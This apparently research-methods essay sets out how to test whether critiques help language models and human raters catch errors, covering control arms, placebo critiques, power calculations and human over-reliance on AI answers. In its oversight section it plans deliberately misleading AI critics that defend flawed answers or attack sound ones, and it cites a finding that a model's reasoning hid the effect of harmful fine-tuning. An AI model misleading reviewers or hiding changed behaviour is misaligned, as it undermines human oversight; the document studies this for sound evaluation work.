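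Some of the apparent human corrections were successful retries by the model. Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had initially got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the discussion and did not clearly contradict itself afterwards. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its answers, pieced together useful information from several questions, or both. Crediting all 72 corrections to human scrutiny would overstate how well people can detect an AI's mistakes.

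### Guided research

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers each work through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

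The guidance did not help. People who received it scored 73%, compared with 74% for those who did not. The guidance was rather poor, since experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that giving people a plausible research plan is better than letting them make their own.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without AI help and also averaged 73%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and it is too small for a close comparison, but its two best members scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

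Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who confirms several true statements in an explanation may become more confident in its conclusion without checking the step that is wrong. Twenty minutes of extra work can therefore strengthen a rater's belief in an error if they have already seen the AI's answer. To measure the effect of a second look alone, researchers need people who have not seen that answer.

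### Empty explanations and planted wrong scores

An explanation might persuade people simply by being there. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), people asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the favour was small, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") worked about as well as a real one. When the favour was larger, the empty reason worked no better than no reason. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on 30 participants using a program that recommended food, and found that empty explanations produced similar levels of trust to real ones.

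Both experiments measured trust rather than accuracy, and neither asked people to check an AI's work. But they suggest a control that Jain and colleagues did not use. One group of raters would see the AI's judgement with its real reasoning, and another would see the same judgement with a sentence such as "the available sources support this conclusion". If both groups followed wrong judgements equally often, the details of the reasoning would not be what misled them.

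Researchers can also measure over-reliance by planting errors in the assistance instead of in the work being rated. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on the five-point scale, and 26 of these changes were clear enough to use in the analysis. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

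Experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points from the AI's original score and 55% of those that were four points away. Experts who missed an error usually did not adopt it, because they rarely revised their own scores. When the AI's score was planted, experts changed their own scores 21% of the time, and only 17% of those changes moved towards the planted error. The agreement ratings were therefore more informative for a supervisor than the revised scores.

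The experts' average error on qualities where the AI's score was genuine fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw its assessment. The reference scores for this comparison came from a researcher who had also read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the experts' original scores as the reference, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10, or roughly 6% to 13% of the initial error.

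Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this gain from the effects of practice or repeated exposure, because no group scored the videos twice without AI help. Tao and colleagues' film-rating task gives a rough idea of how large those effects might be. People in that task answered twice without AI help, and their second answers had about 9% less error than their first, once the squared error is converted back to rating points. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a second look could plausibly account for most of the experts' improvement.

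## Designing an experiment that separates critique from retry

Many studies of critique, like the video-scoring experiment, lack a control that would have been easy to add because the answers, critiques and scoring rules already existed.

### Arms for a model study

Six arms share the same stored first answers. In all but the first, the model then writes one more answer to every question:

1. first answer alone
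2. blind resampling
3. direct revision
4. verdict only, where the model sees its first answer and whether the critic judged it right or wrong
5. shuffled critique
6. real critique

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling − first answer | What does another attempt add? |
| Direct revision − blind resampling | Does seeing the first answer help or hurt? |
| Verdict only − direct revision | What does the verdict add? |
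| Shuffled critique − verdict only | Does irrelevant text help or hurt? |
| Real critique − shuffled critique | What does a diagnosis of this answer add? |
| Real critique − blind resampling | Is the loop better than asking again? |

The first five differences add up to the total gain. The fifth isolates the diagnosis only if each shuffled critique carries the same verdict as the real critique it replaces. A researcher who can run only three kinds of second attempt should keep blind resampling, the shuffled critique and the real critique.

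### Arms for a human study

Raters first judge each item alone. The researchers then assign them at random to one of four groups for the second judgement.

| Group | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Second look without help, at the rater's own pace | Reconsideration and practice (compared with the first judgement) |
| Second look without help, for as long as raters with real critiques take | Extra time |
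| Irrelevant critique | Reading a critique, and the hint that something is wrong |
| Real critique | The critique's content |

Researchers can equalise time by pairing each rater in the second group with one in the fourth and giving both the same number of minutes. All groups should work during the same period, since practice alone closed most of the gap in the fact-checking study. A fifth group could receive only the critic's verdict, as in the model study.

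### Choices that can reverse the result

Whether critique beats blind resampling can depend on how the final answer is chosen. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and after a critique it corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the second answer always counts, critique scores 62.5% and blind resampling scores 50%. If a perfect checker picks between the first and second answers, critique scores 65% and blind resampling scores 75%.

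An experiment that stops as soon as an answer is right is in effect using a perfect checker. If researchers instead store a second answer to every question in every arm, they can apply several selectors (rules for choosing between the two answers) afterwards. The main result should use a selector that the eventual operator would have.

If an experiment retries only the failures, every arm benefits from knowing which answers were wrong, and the experiment can't measure how often a retry turns a right answer wrong. It also selects questions that the model failed partly by bad luck, and the model would solve some of these on any second try. If researchers must restrict a study to failures, they need blind resampling on the same failures for comparison. Otherwise they should retry every question and report results separately for initially right and initially wrong answers.

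Blind retries need randomness, so all second attempts should use the same nonzero temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Otherwise, the difference in temperature could itself change the scores. In Mirzaei's experiment, the 3B model scored 61.3% on MATH-500 with one answer at temperature zero and 55.7% with one random sample. That gap was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is as large as many of the effects under study.

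The result also depends on how compute is measured. When Mirzaei counted the tokens that the 3B model read as well as those it wrote, its deficit from picking among eight answers on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. A study should report attempts, generated tokens and total tokens, and name in advance the one it will match. It should also check its limits on output length. Verma found before the main runs that a limit was cutting off answers in one arm but not in another, so the difference in scores partly measured which arm fitted the limit.

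### Checking the placebo

Meaningless text can change what a model does. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a reasoning model on harmful advice and found that reasoning before answering hid most of the effect on its answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text appeared to hide about half as much, though Kaplan considers that estimate less certain. Researchers therefore have to test a placebo before treating it as neutral.

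An empty notice such as "please review this answer" may imply that the answer is wrong. To check, researchers can show the notice after correct answers and compare how many the model abandons with how many it abandons under direct revision. They can also test whether a conclusion holds with both a neutral and a positive notice, in which case it depends less on the exact wording. *Feedback That Backfires* repeated its analysis with a message that the call had succeeded, because its neutral message, "Call recorded", might have sounded like mild approval.

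If the shuffled arm scores below the verdict-only arm, the shuffled critiques may be lowering scores and making the effect of critique content look larger than it is. Comparing the real-critique arm with the verdict-only arm gives a second estimate of that effect, and a careful report includes both estimates.

Shuffled critiques should come from different questions so that they don't leak hints. *Form, Not Content?* screened its prompts for function names, test values and task identifiers. Researchers can also give the model the question and the shuffled critique without its first answer. If the model does better than with blind resampling, the critique contains something useful.

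Running that check on real critiques shows whether the critic just supplied the solution. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* filtered out such leaks in one condition by removing any comment that contained the reference answer, unless the student's solution already contained it.

The easiest way to match length and confidence is to use every critique exactly twice, once for its own answer and once for another. Both arms then contain the same texts, so their average length and confidence are identical. Pairing critiques of similar length and confidence also keeps the match close for each question. A generic placebo has to be padded to match the critique's length. When *Feedback That Backfires* padded its neutral message with meaningless identifiers, the estimated effect of the failure message fell from 2.84 to 2.43 on a log-probability scale, so a small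 part of the original effect had come from length.

Someone should also read the finished prompts. In a pilot for *Form, Not Content?*, the placebo was missing the task description as well as the error facts, so almost any real feedback would have beaten it. İşcan found and fixed the fault before the main experiment.

Unreadable outputs need to be counted separately in each arm. In *Feedback That Backfires*, a sample dialogue in the prompt led models to copy a speaker's label into their replies, which the program rejected. The rejection rate differed between arms, and the run had to be repeated.

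Researchers can ask human raters afterwards whether the critique seemed to fit the answer. *The nature of alpha modulation through neurofeedback* (2025) used a similar check in an experiment where people tried to control a signal from their own brain activity. The groups that received genuine and sham feedback gave similar ratings of how random it seemed. An irrelevant critique of an essay is much easier to spot than a sham brain signal, so a good placebo might be a critique that makes accurate but unhelpful comments on the same essay.

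### How many questions the study needs

Because all arms answer the same questions, only questions on which two arms differ can show which is better. McNemar's test compares the number that only the first arm got right with the number that only the second did. Let *q* be the share of questions on which exactly one arm is right, and *D* the difference in accuracy that the study should be able to detect. The required number of questions is

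$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{q}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{q-D^2}}{D}\right)^2$$

where the *z* values are 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *D*. Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* gives this formula with code and credits a 1987 paper by Connor. Published formulas differ mainly in their variance term, as *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* explains, but for small differences this hardly matters.

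If 20% of questions change outcome between arms (*q* = 0.20), detecting a 3-point difference (*D* = 0.03) takes about 1,740 questions, and detecting 5 points takes about 630. With 378 questions, the size of MBPP+, the smallest detectable difference is about 6.4 points. If only 10% of questions change outcome, 870 are enough to detect 3 points. A small pilot can estimate *q*, but its estimate of *D* is usually too noisy to use.

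Researchers who run out of questions can sample more answers to each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance into lasting differences between questions and randomness in the answers:

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{D^2}$$

Here *ω*² is the variance of the true difference between arms from question to question, *σ*² is the average variance from randomness within a question, and *K* is the number of answers per question in each arm. If randomness accounts for 0.15 of a total variance of 0.20, an experiment with four answers per question needs about 760 questions to detect a 3-point difference. That takes 3,050 answers per arm, compared with 1,740 at one answer per question, so adding new questions is more efficient than repeating old ones when new ones are available.

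Questions that share a passage or a source count for less than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The remedy is to calculate uncertainty over whole groups of related questions. The same applies to people when each rater works in only one group. If 100 raters each judge 20 items, and judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 judgements are worth

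$$\frac{2000}{1+19\times0.05}\approx 1{,}026$$

independent ones.

The version of McNemar's test also affects power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version, which İşcan used, has considerably less power than the less conservative "mid-p" version.

### Why a null result is not equivalence

Suppose two arms have the same overall accuracy on 378 questions, but on 20% of the questions one arm is right and the other is wrong. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy still runs from about −4.5 to +4.5 points, so the study has not ruled out an effect larger than the 3 points a developer might care about.

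To show that an effect is negligible, researchers must choose a margin in advance and find that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. The margin should be the smallest gain that would change a decision. If the money spent on a critic could buy extra blind samples that raise the score by 2 points, a gain of less than 2 points from the critique's content would not justify the critic. In a human study, the margin might be the smallest rise in missed errors that would make a supervisor reject the method.

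Liang and colleagues chose a 2-point equivalence margin. The 9B model's interval ran from −1.41 to +2.03, exceeding the margin by 0.03 points, and they reported the result as inconclusive. With a 95% interval and *q* at 20%, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 5,250 questions for a 2-point margin and 2,340 for a 3-point margin, assuming the true difference is zero.

A null result also means little if the experiment couldn't have detected a useful critique. Kaplan's method for measuring changes in a model's behaviour includes two checks that critique studies can adapt. The first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, where any difference must be noise. A critique study can do this by running one arm twice. The second check introduces changes of known strength, which a critique study can do by replacing a growing share of shuffled critiques with ones written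 by a critic that can see the correct answer. If scores don't rise with that share, the reviser may be unable to use any critique, and the study provides little evidence about the critic.

### The two-gate rule

A critique can beat blind resampling because of its format, and it can beat a placebo while still doing worse than blind resampling. *Form, Not Content?* therefore required real error content to beat first blind resampling and then the placebos. If it beat only blind resampling, İşcan would attribute the gain to the form of the retry. If it beat both, he would repeat the comparison with hidden tests in a second stage.

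In the prompt experiment, the thresholds were a lead of at least 3 tasks out of 40 over the baseline and at least 5 over each of two placebos. Fixing them in advance prevented İşcan from changing them later, but leads of these sizes can be weak evidence. A lead of 3 could come from three wins and no losses, which would happen by chance one time in eight. A lead of 5 could come from eight wins and three losses, and chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 11% of the time. A better criterion is that the lower end of the lead's confidence interval is above zero.

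İşcan's baseline still used the repair controller, so it isn't suited to deciding whether to run a critique loop at all. The first test for that decision should be whether the loop beats blind resampling with the same selector and budget.

If researchers claim success only when the critique passes both gates, they can test each at the 5% level without further correction, because a false claim can occur only if the critique passes a gate it should have failed. Requiring both also lowers power. Two gates with 80% power each could leave only a 60% chance of passing both, so each should have about 90%.

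Claims about individual comparisons do need correction. The Holm method sorts the *p*-values of *m* comparisons and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. These corrections often change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction.

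### The planned DeFAb comparison

*DeFAb* will test feedback on theory revision, in which a model must add an exception to a rule. In an illustrative task, the theory predicts that all birds fly, and the model must exempt penguins without exempting other birds.

Cooper and colleagues plan to use 128 tasks, two from each of 64 families of related problems. In both main arms, the model makes a proposal and then revises it, with up to 4,096 tokens per call. One arm also gives the model the program's account of the proposal's consequences. This account covers only evidence the model could already see, not the hidden test cases. The other arm, direct revision, omits the account. A third arm, with a single call, is used only to describe first-attempt performance.

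They will calculate a 97.5% interval over families, which allows for a second main comparison elsewhere in the project. They will call the result positive only if the whole interval lies above zero, and practically important only if the estimate is also at least 5 points. They will also record new errors, damage to other predictions, refusals and actual token use.

The plan has no placebo or verdict-only arm, so a positive result could come from the verdict, the diagnosis or the extra text. It also has no blind second attempt, so the study can't show whether the model would do better by starting again.

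The sample is also small. If 20% of tasks change outcome, 128 independent tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 12 points for one model. A true 5-point gain would be detected about one time in six. Averaging over the three trained models in the plan would improve these odds, but similarity within families would worsen them.

### Tests for oversight

A rise in average accuracy can hide over-reliance, so an oversight study should include planted flaws. Each flawed item needs a matching version without the flaw, because a critic that objects to everything will find every planted flaw. The people who plant the flaws should not choose them by checking what the critic misses. The study should also include errors that were not planted.

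The experiment should include some critics instructed to mislead, either by defending a flawed answer or by attacking a sound one, with the same length limit and tone as the honest critics. Raters and revising models should know that critics may be wrong but not which ones are. Researchers can then vary the share of misleading critiques to measure how quickly the benefit of critique disappears as critics become less reliable.

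The results should list four counts for each arm: wrong answers corrected, wrong answers left wrong, right answers kept, and right answers made wrong. In a human study, the equivalents are flaws caught, flaws missed, sound work passed, and sound work rejected.

If a person or an AI judge scores the final answers, the judge should not know which arm produced them. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same on both sides. Critiques can break this condition by changing an answer's style as well as its correctness, so experimenters need to test the judge on answers with known errors, drawn from every arm.

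### A worked plan

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a critic's comments help a coding model fix its programs when no tests are available. The developer would pay for the critic only if its comments produced a gain of at least 3 points.

**Items.** The study uses 2,400 programming problems with hidden tests, which are used only for final scoring. The researchers first run a pilot on 200 separate problems to check that the model solves 40% to 70% of them on its first attempt, estimate *q*, and confirm that critiques written with access to the test results beat shuffled ones. If those critiques don't beat shuffled ones, the researchers fix the setup before continuing.

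The model writes one program per problem, and the critic writes one critique of each program, ending in a verdict. The model then writes a second program for every problem in each of the five remaining arms. That makes 16,800 calls: 2,400 first programs, 2,400 critiques and 12,000 second programs. All second programs use the same temperature and output limit. Each shuffled critique comes from a different problem but has the same verdict as the critique it replaces and a similar length.

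The selector keeps the first program if the critic accepted it and otherwise takes the second. Every arm with a second attempt, including blind resampling, follows this rule, so each uses the same amount of compute to run the critic. The researchers also report the results of always using the second program. A secondary baseline gets the same total number of tokens as the real-critique arm. It generates fresh programs and has the critic check each one, stopping when the critic accepts a program or the tokens run out.

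If *q* is 20%, a sample of about 2,330 problems gives 90% power to detect a 3-point effect at each gate. The chance of passing both gates is then at least 80% if both true effects are that large. The same sample gives about an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 3 points if the true difference is zero. If *q* is higher in the pilot, the researchers increase the sample before starting the experiment.

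**Decision rule.** The first matching row of the table applies. The table's top row and any claim of equivalence use 95% intervals. Any other claim that a difference is above or below zero uses a 97.5% interval because it depends on only one gate.

| Real critique − blind resampling | Real critique − shuffled critique | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Above zero | The diagnosis helps, and the loop beats asking again |
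| Above zero | Within ±3 points | The loop beats asking again, but the diagnosis adds little |
| Below zero | Any result | Asking again works better |
| Includes zero | Above zero | The diagnosis helps a model that sees its first program, but the loop has no proven advantage |
| Any other combination | Any other combination | Inconclusive |

Even if the result is favourable, the developer adopts the critique loop only if it doesn't break many more correct programs than blind resampling does. Among programs that were correct at first, the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase in the share broken must be below 3 percentage points. If half of the first programs are correct and the two arms differ on 10% of those, the interval will extend about 1.8 points either side of the estimate.

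**Misleading critics.** The researchers take 400 further programs that pass the hidden tests and plant a bug in a copy of each. An honest critic and a misleading one review all 800 programs, and the model revises each program after the honest critique, after the misleading critique, and with no critique. Here the researchers always score the revised program, so a critic's verdict can't prevent a change. They report the share of bugs fixed and the share of sound programs broken in each condition. The difference between revision with no critique and revision after a misleading critique shows how much damage a misleading critic can do.
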